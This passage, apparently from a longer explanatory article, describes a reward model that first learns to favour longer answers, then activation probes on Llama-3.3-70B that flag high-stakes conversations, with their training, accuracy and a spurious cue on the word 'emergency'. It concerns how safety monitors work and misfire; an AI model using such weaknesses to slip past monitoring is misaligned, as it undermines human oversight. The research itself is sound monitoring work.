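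In the first stage, the model also learned a shortcut, favouring longer answers, before it learned the task. On Stack Exchange, people tend to prefer longer answers. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer but on only 57% of the others. Its accuracy on the second group rose slowly with more training, while its accuracy on the first stayed about the same. Stopping early, which can keep a student from memorising wrong labels, would have left this one judging answers largely by their length.

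### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

A large model can also serve as the encoder for a very small classifier, called a probe. As an LLM processes a message, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer, and the probe is trained on these activations. If the LLM is already running to answer the user, producing the activations takes no extra compute.

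McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, which produces 8,192 numbers per token. Their main probe has two weights for each number, one used to determine how much the token counts and the other to determine how strongly the token suggests high stakes. The probe uses about 16,000 operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for an LLM with 8 billion parameters.

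For the first stage, GPT-4o wrote and rated about 8,000 examples. McKenzie and colleagues dropped those it rated as borderline or with low confidence. A probe trained only on the remaining examples reached a mean AUC of about 0.92 on six other datasets, which included medical conversations and attempts to provoke harmful replies. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best LLM caught 55%.

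McKenzie and colleagues then trained the probe further on a few examples from four of these collections. It improved with just 32 examples, and with more it overtook Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the same task. Probes trained in two stages also beat probes trained only on the new examples, by a very large margin with few examples and a smaller one with 256.

They also tried pooling, adding five copies of each new example to the synthetic set, and found it slightly worse than training in two stages. But even with the copies, 256 new examples make up only 14% of the pool, and 32 make up 2%. A pool with equal shares of new and synthetic examples might have done better.

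An encoder trained on wrong labels can lose the distinction between two kinds of text. A probe avoids this because the first stage leaves the LLM unchanged, so any distinction in its activations remains available to the second stage. The probe can still learn a misleading clue from the synthetic examples. One version flagged a harmless message about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency".

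This experiment shows that a few real examples can adapt a classifier trained on synthetic text, but not that human labels can correct an LLM's judgement, because GPT-4o labelled the real examples too. People who checked samples of GPT-4o's labels largely agreed with them. The checkers agreed less with one another on collections where "high stakes" is harder to define, and the probes also did worse there. Human labels in the second stage would probably have the most to correct on those collections, but the labellers would first need a clearer definition of "high stakes".
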